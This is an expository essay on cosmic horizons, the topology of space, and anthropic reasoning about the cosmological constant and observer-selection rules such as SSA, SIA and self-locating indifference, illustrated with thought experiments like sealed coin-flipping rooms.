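The third figure, 16 billion light years, cannot be the farthest we can probe beyond the visible region, because it lies well inside that region. Ellis and Uzan treat the Hubble radius and the visual horizon as close in size, although the visual horizon is about three times as far away. If they meant 1.15 times the size of the visible region, the figure would agree with more recent work on finite spaces. On either reading, real observations fall well short of the theoretical limit.

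Inflation does not change these limits, although cosmologists often say that they observe "super-horizon" waves. Ellis and Uzan explain that these waves were longer than the Hubble radius when that radius was much smaller. The waves now fit inside the visible region, so observing them does not mean seeing past today's horizon.

### Whether space closes on itself

The topology of space is the way its parts connect, including whether a traveller who kept going straight could return to where she started. Curvature alone does not determine topology, and in *The Topology of the Universe* (2026), Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues in the COMPACT collaboration call the belief that it does a long-standing misconception. Flat space can connect up in 18 different ways, ten of which make it finite. Negatively curved space can also be finite, so even a confirmed positive value of Ω_K, which indicates negative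 curvature, would not prove that the universe is infinite.

A closed universe is finite whatever its topology, but its topology affects its size. Soon after Einstein proposed a universe shaped like a three-dimensional sphere, Willem de Sitter suggested treating opposite points of the sphere as the same point. This would halve the volume without changing the curvature. Bounds such as 251 horizon volumes depend on the assumption that no separate points of the sphere are treated as the same point.

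The best-known test of the topology of space is a search for matching circles in the microwave background. This radiation comes to us from a sphere of matter about 91 billion light years across, with us at its centre. If space closes on itself, light that has travelled round it shows us a copy of our own location some distance away, with its own sphere around it. If the copy is nearer than the diameter of the sphere, the two spheres cross in a circle. We see this circle in one direction, and an observer at the copy would see it in another. Because the copy is our own location, both views appear on our sky, as two circles with the same sequence of hot and cold spots.

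In flat space, the angular radius α of each circle depends on the distance d to the copy and the diameter D of the sphere:

cos α = d/D.

A copy at a distance of 80 percent of the diameter would produce circles with a radius of about 37 degrees. The circles shrink as the copy gets farther away and vanish when its distance equals the diameter. The match would not be perfect, partly because moving gas in the early universe and gravity along the light's path also affect the temperatures we measure.

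Astronomers have found no matching circles. One early sign of them turned out to be a software error. The search rules out any straight route around the universe that leads back to us and is shorter than about 90 billion light years (98.5 percent of the sphere's diameter), unless the route runs close to the plane of the Milky Way.

The limit applies only to routes that pass through us. Copi and colleagues stress that in many topologies some places have shorter routes than others. Suppose two opposite faces of a region are joined with a sixth of a turn. A traveler on the axis of the turn who goes straight through one face returns to her starting point, but one far from the axis comes back a long way from where she started and may have to cross six times to get home. In finite or partly finite flat spaces that preserve left and right, the shortest route anywhere can be as little as a sixth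 as long as the shortest one through us, so the search does not rule out a route of 15 billion light years somewhere else. In one kind of space, where the turn can be any angle, there is no minimum length.

Astronomers could also detect a finite space that is slightly too large to produce matching circles. Just as a drum can sound only certain notes, a finite space permits only certain wavelengths, and these differ with direction. This makes features of different sizes in the microwave background slightly correlated, whereas in the simplest infinite space they would be independent. The correlations are weak, so astronomers have to combine many of them and compare the whole pattern with the one expected for each topology.

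An ideal measurement by this method could in principle detect some topologies when the shortest route through us is as long as 1.3 times the sphere's diameter. Researchers using Planck data have reached about 1.03 times the diameter for the few topologies they have tested. Copi and colleagues expect a full analysis of those data to reach about 1.05 and think the planned LiteBIRD satellite might reach 1.2.

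Three-dimensional maps of matter could reveal more than the microwave background, which shows only the surface of a sphere. A map of the sphere's interior would contain roughly 30 times as many useful waves. Mihaylov and colleagues calculate that, for two sample topologies, a complete map without errors would detect spaces up to 25 percent larger than the microwave background can. No existing survey is close to complete. Radio surveys of early hydrogen might one day extend over 82 percent of the distance to the edge of the sphere, but even they would not record the same place twice, so they would also have to rely on correlations.

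If astronomers found such a signal, they would learn about space outside the visible region without assuming that it resembles the inside, because the way space connects up would limit which waves can exist here. But failing to find one shows only that space does not close on itself within a distance slightly larger than the region we see.

### Whether the bounds can be trusted

Ellis and Uzan object to using limits on Ω_K as evidence about scales much larger than the visible universe. Such arguments extrapolate from the data by assuming that space has a simple topology on those scales and that the Copernican principle still holds there. Astronomers cannot test either assumption.

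The objection correctly points out that, like the ant on the sand dune, we could live in an atypical region of a much larger space that curves differently elsewhere. The figure of 251 horizon volumes follows from the measured curvature only if every one of them curves like ours.

One could reply that scientists often trust a well-tested theory in places where they haven't tested it. Nobody has sampled the centre of the Sun, but physicists are confident about conditions there because they know the laws of nuclear physics and gravity and can measure the Sun's mass and brightness. If extrapolation were never allowed, they would have to give up this knowledge too.

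The comparison only partly holds. What happens at the centre of the Sun affects its surface, so measurements of the surface can show that a theory of the centre is wrong. We have no such check on matter beyond the particle horizon, and general relativity by itself allows space there to curve and connect in many ways. Defenders of the size bounds need a theory that also explains why distant conditions should resemble ours.

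Inflation is the leading candidate. It would have stretched a small patch, whose parts had already had time to influence one another, into a smooth region larger than the one we see. According to the 2009 paper by Vardanyan and colleagues, the curvature that remains is roughly

|Ω_K| ≈ e^(−2N),

where N counts how many times space grew by a factor of e, about 2.7, before the stage of inflation that shaped the region now in view. If N was 10, |Ω_K| is about two billionths and the curvature radius is about 22,000 Hubble radii. Typical models of inflation predict enough growth to put any curvature or unusual topology far out of sight. If inflation happened, as the near-flatness of space and the seeds of galaxies suggest, we have good reason to expect that space just beyond the horizon resembles space just inside it.

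But inflation does not support the assumption that space is uniform at every distance. Ellis and Uzan point out that in chaotic inflation, quantum fluctuations make inflation last longer in some places than in others. In that case the universe breaks up into many domains and is not uniform on the largest scales, so the Copernican assumption behind the size bounds is false. Inflation can therefore justify extrapolating some distance beyond the horizon, but it undermines any estimate of the total size. How far the extrapolation is safe depends on N, which nobody has measured.

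In some models, the domains are bubbles that form within a larger inflating space. Each bubble is negatively curved inside, so its inhabitants would measure a positive Ω_K and might conclude that space is infinite. Ellis and Uzan argue that if the larger space was closed before the bubbles formed, it remains finite at any finite time afterwards. If we live in such a bubble, we can infer the bubble's curvature from the sign of Ω_K, but not whether the larger space is finite. A collision with another bubble might leave a circular mark on the microwave background, which would be evidence that at least one other bubble exists. The mark would almost certainly not show whether the cosmological constant has a different value there, and nearly all other bubbles would remain unobservable.

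Measurable curvature would also make inflation a weaker basis for extrapolation. By the formula above, an Ω_K of 0.0021 corresponds to an N of only about 3, so inflation would have stopped soon after making the region we see look nearly flat. Copi and colleagues note that the universe would then have had to be very smooth before inflation began, or we would still see the earlier unevenness. They mention one known exception, an open universe that emerges already smooth from an earlier period of inflation, as the bubbles do. Without such an explanation, astronomers who confirmed the DESI value would know the curvature radius of our region but would have less reason to expect the same curvature far beyond the horizon.

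## Why an observer in a rare region may notice nothing unusual

If inflation divided the universe into domains with different properties, ours could be one domain in a billion and still look ordinary to the people in it. Whether they would have reason to be surprised depends on what "improbable" means, since the word has at least three senses here:

- A situation is rare among regions if few regions are in it.
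- It is rare among observers if few observers are in it.
- It is surprising given a theory if the theory makes an observer unlikely to find it and some credible rival makes her much more likely to.

A situation can be rare among regions without being rare among observers. Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, discusses an example from biology. For the past 500 million years, every one of your ancestors lived long enough to reproduce. Countless other animals did not, so an unbroken line of descent is rare among all the lines that ever began, but every living animal has one.

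*Are There Many Worlds?* (Gerig, 2014) considers a case in which 99.9 percent of worlds contain a million observers each and the other 0.1 percent contain a trillion each. In 1,000 such worlds, the 999 ordinary ones hold about a billion observers in total, and the crowded one holds a trillion. Crowded worlds are rare, but about 99.9 percent of observers live in one. Gerig warns that an observer in a crowded world might wrongly conclude that most worlds are like hers.

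If she thought nature had picked only one world at random, her situation would be surprising, because that world would have had a 99.9 percent chance of being ordinary. Finding herself in a crowded world would therefore favour the theory that there are many worlds by about a thousand to one. This calculation relies on the typicality assumption and assumes that she would exist under either theory.

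### A million sealed rooms

Suppose a million people sit in sealed rooms and each flips a coin 20 times. The coins are either all fair or all two-headed. The participants can see how their coins land but cannot inspect them.

A fair coin has a (1/2)²⁰ chance of landing heads 20 times in a row, or 1 in 1,048,576. The chance that at least one of a million fair coins does so is

1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.61.

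If the coins are two-headed, every room gets 20 heads.

Suppose everyone is awake and one participant sees 20 heads. The probability of this is 1 if the coins are two-headed and 1 in 1,048,576 if they are fair, so her evidence favours two-headed coins by about a million to one. Any particular mixed sequence of heads and tails is just as improbable with fair coins, but it would give her no reason to suspect two-headed coins, because they could not have produced it.

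In a second version, everyone is asleep and machines flip the coins. The organisers wake only the people whose coins landed heads all 20 times. If the coins are fair, all-heads rooms are as rare as before, but everyone awake is in one. The evidence now has two natural descriptions, which lead to very different answers.

| Who is awake | Evidence | Probability if coins are fair | Probability if two-headed | Odds for two-headed coins |
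|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | "I saw 20 heads" | 1/1,048,576 | 1 | about 1,000,000 to 1 |
| Only people in all-heads rooms | "Someone woke" | 0.61 | 1 | about 1.6 to 1 |
| Only people in all-heads rooms | "I woke" | 1/1,048,576 | 1 | about 1,000,000 to 1 |

"Someone woke" is true if any of the million coins lands heads every time, but "I woke" is true only if one particular coin does. An outside journalist who hears only that someone woke should therefore use the odds of 1.6 to 1. A participant who wakes knows that she herself woke, which is more specific, so she should use the odds of a million to one. Her situation is common among people who are awake, but it is still surprising if the coins are fair.

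Her evidence is stronger only because she had a room before the machine flipped her coin. Suppose the journalist picks one of the rooms whose occupants woke and calls it "this room". His statement "This room got 20 heads" is less specific than her "I woke", because he would have said the same about whichever of those rooms he picked. His evidence still favours two-headed coins by only 1.6 to 1.

### Hacking's gambler and White's sleepers

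The same difficulty arises when people cite the conditions life needs as evidence for many universes. Many physicists think the constants of nature are fine-tuned for life, meaning small changes to them would have made life impossible. If gravity had been a little stronger, for instance, the universe would have collapsed soon after the Big Bang. If there are many universes with different constants, it is more likely that at least one suits life.

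Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, works this out for a choice between one universe and two. Let b be the chance that any given universe suits life, and give the two hypotheses equal prior probabilities. After one learns that at least one universe suits life, the probability that there is only one is

1/(3 − b).

If b is tiny, this is about 1/3, so the evidence favours two universes by two to one. With more universes, the evidence can be much stronger.

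In 1987 Ian Hacking objected that such arguments resemble a gambler's mistake. *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2022) quotes his example, in which a bystander asks a gambler whether the dice have been rolled many times that night. The gambler waits for the next roll, sees a double six and concludes that they probably have. But the chance of a double six on that roll is 1/36 however many rolls came before it. Hacking called this mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy. The ordinary gambler's fallacy is to think that a double six is more likely because there hasn't been one for a while.

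Hacking objected to a theory in which universes follow one another in time, and in 2000 Roger White extended the objection to universes that exist side by side. White accepted that more universes make it more likely that some universe suits life, but denied that they make it more likely that this one does. We know that this universe suits life, and White argued that we may not replace that evidence with the vaguer fact that some universe does. Similarly, if you know only that someone is sick, that may be some evidence that Adam got drunk last night, but it is no longer evidence once you know that the sick person is you.

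*Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) accepts that the gambler reasons badly but denies that arguments for many universes contain the same mistake. Bradley explains how they might differ by comparing several ways someone could come to see a double six. The same cases can be constructed with the sealed rooms. Suppose all the coins are fair, but the participant does not know whether there is one room or a million.

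| How she comes to see 20 heads | Probability with one room | Probability with a million rooms | Odds for a million rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| She walks into a room and watches the flips (Hacking) | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 | 1 to 1 |
| She is asleep, and the organisers wake her if any room gets 20 heads (P. J. McGrath) | 1/1,048,576 | 0.61 | about 640,000 to 1 |
| She is asleep in her own room, and they wake her only if that room gets 20 heads (White) | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 | 1 to 1 |
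| She is one of a million candidates, each with a possible room, and they wake her only if her room exists and gets 20 heads (Bradley) | about 1 in a trillion | 1/1,048,576 | 1,000,000 to 1 |

In McGrath's case, the participant can point to the flips in front of her, just as Hacking's gambler can point to his roll. Her evidence is as specific as his, but it favours a million rooms because any successful room would have woken her. Bradley concludes that how someone gets the evidence matters more than how specific it is.

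The dispute is then about which case resembles ours. White argues that no mechanism links us to other universes in the way that the organisers link McGrath's sleeper to every room, so we have no reason to think that we would have existed if a different universe had suited life. Bradley replies that it is enough that we could have existed in another universe, and that whatever conditions produced us could have occurred there.

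Bradley adds that the hypothesis of many universes gains support even if we could have existed only in this one, because this one is more likely to exist if there are more universes. In the fourth case in the table, for example, the participant's evidence for a million rooms is that she has a room, and the 20 heads add nothing. Friederich suggests White could reply that this explains why our universe exists, but not why it suits life.

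Isaacs and colleagues agree with White that we should use our most specific evidence, but they disagree with him about what it implies. They imagine that there are either one or two universes, with labels on the outside that nobody inside can read. Roger lives in Universe One and calls his universe Alpha. The chance that Universe One contains life does not depend on whether Universe Two exists. But Roger does not know that Alpha is Universe One, so he cannot assume that the probability he should give to "Alpha contains life" is also independent of whether Universe Two exists. The journalist's "this room" is misleading in a similar way.

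They then apply three leading rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world. Under all three, the fact that our universe contains fine-tuned life is evidence for many universes. But under one, fine-tuning adds nothing to the evidence we already get from being alive.

Epstein (2016), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, rejects the rule that we must always use our most specific evidence. Epstein would judge the outcome of a chance process using only descriptions that were available before anyone saw the outcome. A sleeper who knows her room number can describe her room in advance, but nobody could have picked out our universe before it existed. Epstein's rule therefore seems to leave us with the vaguer evidence that some universe suits life.

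We are unlike White's sleeper because nobody was waiting in this universe to find out whether it would suit life. We are also unlike McGrath's, because nobody was waiting outside all the universes to wake in whichever one succeeded. The best reason to think White is wrong is that the three rules give the same answer to this question, though they differ on much else.

Friederich doubts that the question has a definite answer. The Earth also seems fine-tuned for life, for example in its size and its distance from the Sun. Most people are satisfied with the explanation that there are many planets and we had to find ourselves on one that suits life. But astronomers have detected other planets, so nobody needs to infer their existence from the Earth's suitability for life. Without that evidence, someone could consistently say that this suitability was just luck and that inferring other planets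 from it would be the inverse gambler's fallacy. We have no independent evidence for other universes, and Friederich thinks that accepted standards of reasoning may not settle the question without it.

### A universe in which someone sees everything

In a large enough universe, knowing only that someone saw a particular result can be useless, as with Srednicki and Hartle's red and blue cycles. With ten million sealed rooms instead of one million, the chance that at least one fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row is about 0.9999, almost as high as with two-headed coins.

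*Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom 2002) shows that this threatens cosmology. Black holes emit particles at random, so each has a tiny chance of emitting any given object, even a human brain in any given state. Other chance fluctuations could produce the same things. In an infinite universe with infinitely many black holes, every observation a human could make will therefore occur somewhere.

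Suppose that one theory, T₁, puts the temperature of the microwave background at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and another, T₂, puts it at 3.1. Let B be the statement that the universe is big enough for someone to make every possible observation, and let E be the statement that someone measures 2.7 degrees. Then

P(E | T₁ and B) ≈ P(E | T₂ and B) ≈ 1,

so E does not favour either theory. The same would be true of any other measurement, and Bostrom points out that the argument is not limited to cosmology. If E were all the evidence we had, no observation could support any scientific theory over another once we accepted that the universe was this big.

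Both theories predict the evidence equally well from the start. This makes the problem worse than the familiar one that we can always save a theory by changing some other assumption, since such a change usually makes the theory less plausible. Trusting our instruments does not help, because in a big enough universe chance also produces working thermometers in unusual patches of space where the radiation really is at the wrong temperature.

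Bostrom solves this by using the more specific evidence that *we* measure 2.7 degrees. Nearly everyone who measures the temperature gets this result on the first theory, but only observers who are deluded or in very unusual places get it on the second. If one observer in a trillion got it on the second theory, our measurement would favour the first by about a trillion to one. To turn this fraction of observers into a probability for us, Bostrom needs a version of the typicality assumption, which he calls the self-sampling assumption.

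Describing the evidence in terms of "someone" also strongly favours large universes over small ones. Isaacs and colleagues compare a single universe with a collection of 10¹⁰⁰, and give the collection a prior probability of one in a million. Suppose the only evidence is that someone reads a certain 410-page book of random letters. The chance that anyone reads that book is minute, but it is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times greater if there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes. This makes the collection all but certain despite its low prior probability, a kind of result that Isaacs and colleagues call "alien".

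If we instead count what we ourselves observe, the existence of many universes helps explain some facts but not others. *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, a chapter of Bostrom's book on the subject, distinguishes two kinds of physical constant. If observers can exist only when a constant falls in a narrow range, everyone in a collection of universes will find a value in that range, as when only the people in all-heads rooms are woken. If observers can exist whatever the value, most of them will find values different from ours, and having more universes doesn't make our own observation more probable, as in the version where everyone is awake.

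### The small density of empty space

The cosmological constant acts like an energy that fills empty space and does not thin out as space expands. In the standard model of cosmology, its density today is about 2.2 times that of matter. The simplest estimates of this density from quantum physics are about 120 orders of magnitude too large, and physicists have no accepted explanation for the difference.

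In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg argued that nobody could observe an energy of empty space as large as those estimates. Galaxies grow when gravity pulls together patches of matter that are slightly denser than average. If the energy of empty space dominates before this happens, the accelerating expansion prevents the patches from collapsing. Without galaxies there would presumably be no observers.

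*Limitations of anthropic predictions for the cosmological constant Λ* (2008) gives the resulting limit in a simple form:

ρ_Λ ≤ (1 + z)³ ρ_m.

Here ρ_Λ is the energy density of empty space, ρ_m is the density of matter today, and z is the redshift at which galaxies form. Distances at that time were smaller by a factor of 1 + z, so matter was denser by a factor of (1 + z)³. According to *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*, Weinberg took z to be about 4.5, but astronomers have since found dwarf galaxies at redshifts as high as 10. A redshift of 4.5 gives a limit of about 170 times the present density of matter, or 75 times the value of ρ_Λ that astronomers later measured. A redshift of 10 gives a limit of about 1,300 times the present density of matter, or 600 times the measured value. A large negative cosmological constant would also prevent life, because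 the universe would collapse too soon.

When Weinberg wrote, astronomers had not detected a cosmological constant, and many physicists expected it to be exactly zero. His limit was only a few orders of magnitude above what observations then allowed. *Categorizing Different Approaches to the Cosmological Constant Problem* reports that this led him to predict that astronomers would soon find a non-zero value. They found one in 1998 by observing supernovae.

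A limit of this kind explains the small value only if the constant varies between regions. Suppose its values are spread evenly from zero up to the simplest quantum estimate. Only about one region in 10¹¹⁷ would then have a value small enough for galaxies to form, but every observer would live in such a region and measure a small value.

The value we measure is also well below Weinberg's limit, which needs a separate explanation. If all values up to 600 times ours were equally common among observers, only about one observer in 600 would find a value as small as ours. *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle* therefore describes the observed value as quite unlikely even after allowing for the limit.

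But observers would not be spread so evenly. At the limit, galaxies can barely form, and *Solutions to the cosmological constant problems* points out that most observers will be where galaxies are plentiful. To predict what an observer will find, one multiplies the proportion of regions with each value by the number of observers in them:

P(observing ρ_Λ) ∝ P(a region has ρ_Λ) × (number of observers in such a region).

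This calculation also puts most of Gerig's observers in the crowded worlds. *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* assumes that every value of the constant that permits life occurs in the same proportion of regions, because the range of such values is so narrow that the proportion should hardly change across it. To estimate how the number of observers varies with the constant, it uses the fraction of matter that eventually collapses into objects large enough to form stars and keep the heavy elements they make.

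*Anthropic prediction for Lambda and the Q catastrophe* similarly counts the matter that ends up in giant galaxies like ours, with masses of at least a trillion Suns. The observed value of the cosmological constant then falls well within the range expected for 95 percent of observers. *Solutions to the cosmological constant problems* quotes an estimate, made before the supernova discovery, that the energy density of empty space was at most about ten times that of matter and probably close to that limit. The measured ratio of 2.2 is lower but of a similar size.

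White's objection matters less here because these calculations start from the assumption that there are many regions, rather than inferring it from the existence of life. They test whether observers in those regions would usually find a value like ours. But they need a physical theory that lets the constant vary and predicts how common each value is. *Solutions to the cosmological constant problems* calls the anthropic explanation incomplete without one.

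Anthropic predictions also depend on how one counts observers, as Glenn Starkman and Roberto Trotta argued in 2006. According to an online *Preprint archive* of work on anthropic reasoning, one of their papers argues that nobody has solved the problem of how to count them for the cosmological constant. Suppose there are 100 regions with a large constant for every one with a small constant, that each region has the same number of galaxies, and that observers can survive 10,000 times longer where the constant is small. Regions with a large constant then contain 99 percent of the galaxies but only 1 percent of the total time available for observation.

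In *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, Huang (2026) also reports that different ways of weighting universes lead to drastically different predictions. Huang asks whether to count cosmologists, all human beings alive now, or everyone who has ever lived, and considers it hopeless to find a well-defined way of counting observers. He instead weights each universe by how long it could support observers. In his model, the cosmological constant is negative, but a field that changes over time makes the total energy of empty space positive for a while. Every such universe eventually collapses, typically after a few tens of billions of years, so the time available for observation is finite.

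Huang calculates that a randomly chosen moment of observation has about a 40 percent chance of falling when matter makes up between 10 and 90 percent of the universe's energy. Our universe, at 31 percent, is well inside that range. He does not claim that his weighting method is the best, but his model also predicts that dark energy changes at a moderate rate, which astronomers can test.

The physicists Irit Maor, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman object to assuming that we are typical. They point out that we know of only one form of life in one universe, as Zyga (2008) reports in *What Anthropic Reasoning Can Really Tell Us*. Other forms might exist under conditions that would kill us, and we have no idea how common they are. Without the typicality assumption, they argue, the existence of life cannot explain the value of the constant, and we learn only that the observed value is compatible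 with our existence.

Koberinski and colleagues think physicists should treat the anthropic "prediction" as a plausible constraint. That seems right, because the calculated probabilities depend on a choice of weighting that nobody has yet justified. Weinberg's upper limit is more secure. It assumes that observers need galaxies and that the rest of physics stays the same, but it does not depend on how many observers there are or how we count them.

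## Whether to reason as a randomly chosen observer

Anthropic predictions of the cosmological constant usually treat us as if we had been picked at random from many observers, although no such draw took place. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether this assumption is justified and about which observers the imaginary draw should include.

### Four rules

Let H be a hypothesis about the universe and E an observer's evidence. If H is true, some chosen set contains n observers, k of whom have evidence E.

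Under Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if she were a random sample from her reference class, the set of observers with whom she compares herself. The likelihood of her evidence is

P(E | H) = k/n,

averaged over the possible values of k and n if H leaves them to chance. Haggstrom (2022), in *Another presumptuous philosopher*, describes the procedure. Someone who accepts SSA starts with a prior that takes no account of observers, then updates on finding herself in a particular body at a particular place and time.

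Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which goes back to a 1992 paper by Dennis Dieks, an observer also treats her own existence as evidence that there are many observers. She multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies:

P(H | I exist) ∝ P(H) × n,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If she then applies SSA as well, n cancels:

P(H | E) ∝ P(H) × n × k/n = P(H) × k.

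Only the number of observers with her evidence now matters, so it makes no difference who else is in the reference class.

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, use neither assumption. They take the evidence to be only that the data E occur at least once, somewhere in the universe:

P(E | H) = P(k ≥ 1 | H).

If the data have an independent chance p of occurring in each of N places, this equals 1 − (1 − p)^N.

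The newest rule is the principle of self-locating indifference, which Azhar and colleagues proposed in 2026. It applies to an observer at a single instant. Her subjective state, S, is everything she believes at that instant about herself and her surroundings, true or not. A cosmological theory T allows many possible universes, each with its own probability. She calculates as if someone had generated a huge collection of universes with those probabilities and picked her at random from everyone in the collection who is in state S. If universe w contains n(w) such people, and E is true of k(w) of them, then

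P(E | S, T) = Σ P(w) k(w) / Σ P(w) n(w),

where the sums run over all the universes that the theory allows. To compare rival theories, she puts these likelihoods into Bayes' theorem in the usual way.

Azhar and colleagues imagine a theory that allows two universes. One has a probability of 1/3 and contains a single person in state S, who is about to have a heart attack. The other has a probability of 2/3 and contains two people in state S, one of whom is about to have a heart attack. A collection of 300 universes would contain about 100 people in state S from universes of the first kind and 400 from the second. Of these 500 people, 300 are about to have heart attacks, so anyone in state S should put her own risk at 60 percent.

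The rules can disagree sharply about the sealed rooms, where a million people each get 20 coin flips and the coins are either all fair or all two-headed. The table gives the odds in favour of two-headed coins for a participant who finds 20 heads, and for one who wakes because her room got 20 heads.

| Rule | Everyone is awake | Only people in all-heads rooms wake |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with all participants in the reference class | about 1,000,000 to 1 | about 1,000,000 to 1 |
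| SSA, with only people who are awake | about 1,000,000 to 1 | about 1.6 to 1 |
| SIA combined with SSA | about 1,000,000 to 1 | about 1,000,000 to 1 |
| At least one occurrence | about 1.6 to 1 | about 1.6 to 1 |
| Self-locating indifference | about 1,000,000 to 1 | about 1,000,000 to 1, if she remembers going to sleep |

The condition in the last row matters because self-locating indifference requires an earlier state to update from. A participant who remembers going to sleep can ask how likely someone in that state was to wake. If her memories begin when she wakes, everyone in her subjective state is awake whichever coins the organisers used, so being awake has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses and the odds depend entirely on her priors.

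### Who belongs in the reference class

SSA gives two answers for the second version of the sealed rooms because it does not specify whether sleepers count. This is the reference class problem, which is much harder to avoid in cosmology. In *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, Garriga and Vilenkin (2007) mention the question of whether to include chimpanzees. They answer that the ideal class contains exactly those observers who have the same information as oneself, including details such as the name of one's dog. None of these observers can tell which one she is, so treating them alike is not arbitrary. When they all make a measurement, the class splits into groups with different results, and the probability of each result is the fraction of the class that gets it.

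If everyone in the class has evidence E, however, then k equals n, and an observer can infer from E only that the class is not empty. SSA then gives the same answer as the at-least-once rule. A cosmologist who wants to explain the measured value of the cosmological constant must therefore widen the class to include observers who measured other values. Garriga and Vilenkin do so by setting aside what they know about the constant and keeping the rest of physics fixed. Azhar and colleagues would reason from what was known just before the discovery, but they admit it is hard to say which priors would have been reasonable then, because later knowledge may bias the choice.

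Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, thinks it is too strict to require that all observers in the reference class have identical information. In an example of Bostrom's, a hundred prisoners sit in separate cells, and ninety cells are blue on the outside while ten are red. Each prisoner should presumably be 90 percent confident that hers is blue, although no two prisoners have the same memories. Friederich would include every observer one could possibly be, given one's background information. The prisoners can then count one another despite their different memories, because those memories don't help anyone work out which cell she is in. To explain something we have already measured, we still have to decide how much of our knowledge to set aside, and Friederich doubts there is a single best way to decide.

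### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA avoids the reference class problem but leads to a conclusion that many people find unacceptable. Bostrom imagines that physicists have narrowed the possible fundamental theories to two, which seem equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. As the physicists prepare an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher would still consider the larger one a million times more probable.

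SSA without SIA also has odd consequences. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that about 60 billion have lived so far. Under SSA, a person's chance of having her particular place in the birth order is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. SSA therefore favours the early end of humanity by a thousand to one, which philosophers call the doomsday argument. SIA favours the larger population by the same factor, so the two cancel, and some philosophers accept SIA for this reason.

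Azhar and colleagues call the philosopher's conclusion absurd. Their principle does not favour theories with more observers, but within a single theory it gives more weight to possible universes with more observers. Suppose a theory allows two equally probable universes, one containing a million people in some subjective state and the other only one. By their formula, a person in that state is a million times more likely to be in the first universe.

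They defend this weighting by imagining that someone outside the universe numbers the people in that state, starting from 1, and tells one of them that she is number 1. Each possible universe contains exactly one person with that number, so they assume that she should now consider the two universes equally probable. But in the crowded universe she was just as likely to have any other number up to a million, so before she learned her number, that universe must have been a million times more probable than the other.

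Someone who rejects the weighting can reverse this argument. She starts by giving the two universes equal probabilities. Having the number 1 was certain in the small universe but a one-in-a-million chance in the crowded one, so once she learns her number, she considers the small universe a million times more probable. The doomsday argument has the same structure. The two sides disagree about whether the odds are even before or after she learns her number, and the physical theory doesn't determine which.

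In *The No-Boundary Measure in the Regime of Eternal Inflation* (2010), Hartle, Stephen Hawking and Thomas Hertog weight each universe that contains at least one copy of us only by its own probability, regardless of how many observers it has. Within a given universe, they assume that we are equally likely to be any of the copies, which they describe as the simplest assumption. In the heart attack example, this gives a risk of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 67 percent instead of 60.

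Self-locating indifference avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem only if two theories can be clearly distinguished from two outcomes of one theory. Suppose the physicists learn that both of their universes are possible outcomes of a single theory, and that a random event with even odds decided between them. Azhar and colleagues' formula now favours the larger universe by a trillion to one, which is the philosopher's conclusion. Yet the physicists are exactly as unsure about the size of the universe as they were before they learned this. Azhar and colleagues could reply that a theory gives probabilities for its own outcomes, whereas nothing gives probabilities for the theories themselves. That reply is consistent, but it makes an enormous difference in probability depend on how physicists happen to divide their hypotheses into theories.

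### Humans and Jovians

Hartle and Srednicki's case against assuming typicality can be set out in five steps:

1. "We" means the community of human scientists, and our data are everything it knows.
2. Bayes' theorem compares theories by the probability they give to those data.
3. Observers with different data have no bearing on that probability, however many there are.
4. In a large universe, observers elsewhere may have exactly our data. We don't know how many there are, so all we know is that our data occur at least once.
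5. We have no evidence that a physical process picked us at random from a set of observers, so we should not calculate as if one had.

It follows that we cannot use our data to distinguish between two theories if the data are certain to occur somewhere under both, even if they are common under one and extremely rare under the other.

Hartle and Srednicki illustrate the irrelevance of other observers with an example about Jupiter. Theory A predicts that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and, because the planet is so much larger than Earth, greatly outnumber humans, say by 999 to 1. Theory B predicts that there are none. If the reference class contains all intelligent beings in the solar system, the self-sampling assumption makes the probability of being human 1/1,000 on theory A and 1 on theory B. We could then be nearly certain that Jupiter is uninhabited without ever looking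 at it, which Hartle and Srednicki consider absurd. In their own calculation, the data are that 6.57 billion humans exist, and a theory's likelihood is the probability it gives to that number, summed over every possible number of Jovians. Nobody has observed how many Jovians there are, so a theory gains or loses nothing by predicting a lot of them.

Garriga and Vilenkin reply that a different prior can offset the low likelihood. Suppose someone knows only that she is an intelligent being in the solar system. Under SIA, she favours theory A by a thousand to one. When she discovers that she is human, the likelihood of 1/1,000 cancels this factor exactly, and she has learned nothing about Jupiter. Garriga and Vilenkin adopt SIA only for the sake of argument. Anyone who relies on this reply must also accept the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning.

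Azhar and colleagues instead blame the reference class. They point out that someone who assumed she was typical of life on Earth would conclude she was almost certainly a single-celled organism. Self-locating indifference compares a person only with others in her own subjective state, and no human shares the subjective state of a creature floating in Jupiter's atmosphere. We were also never unsure whether we were human, so we have no update to make.

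They then change the story so that their principle applies. Everyone lives on Earth, and some people carry a "jovian gene" that has no noticeable effect in ordinary life. On theory A, 100 billion people carry the gene and 100 million don't. On theory B, only the 100 million non-carriers exist. A patient catches a rare disease, and her doctor, who strongly favours theory A, gives her an antibiotic that cures carriers within three days but gives everyone else a painful rash for a month. She gets the rash. The probability of this was 1/1,001 on theory A and 1 on theory B, so if the doctor was 99 percent confident in theory A, that confidence should fall to about 9 percent. It seems quite reasonable in this case to draw a conclusion about a hidden population from one person's experience.

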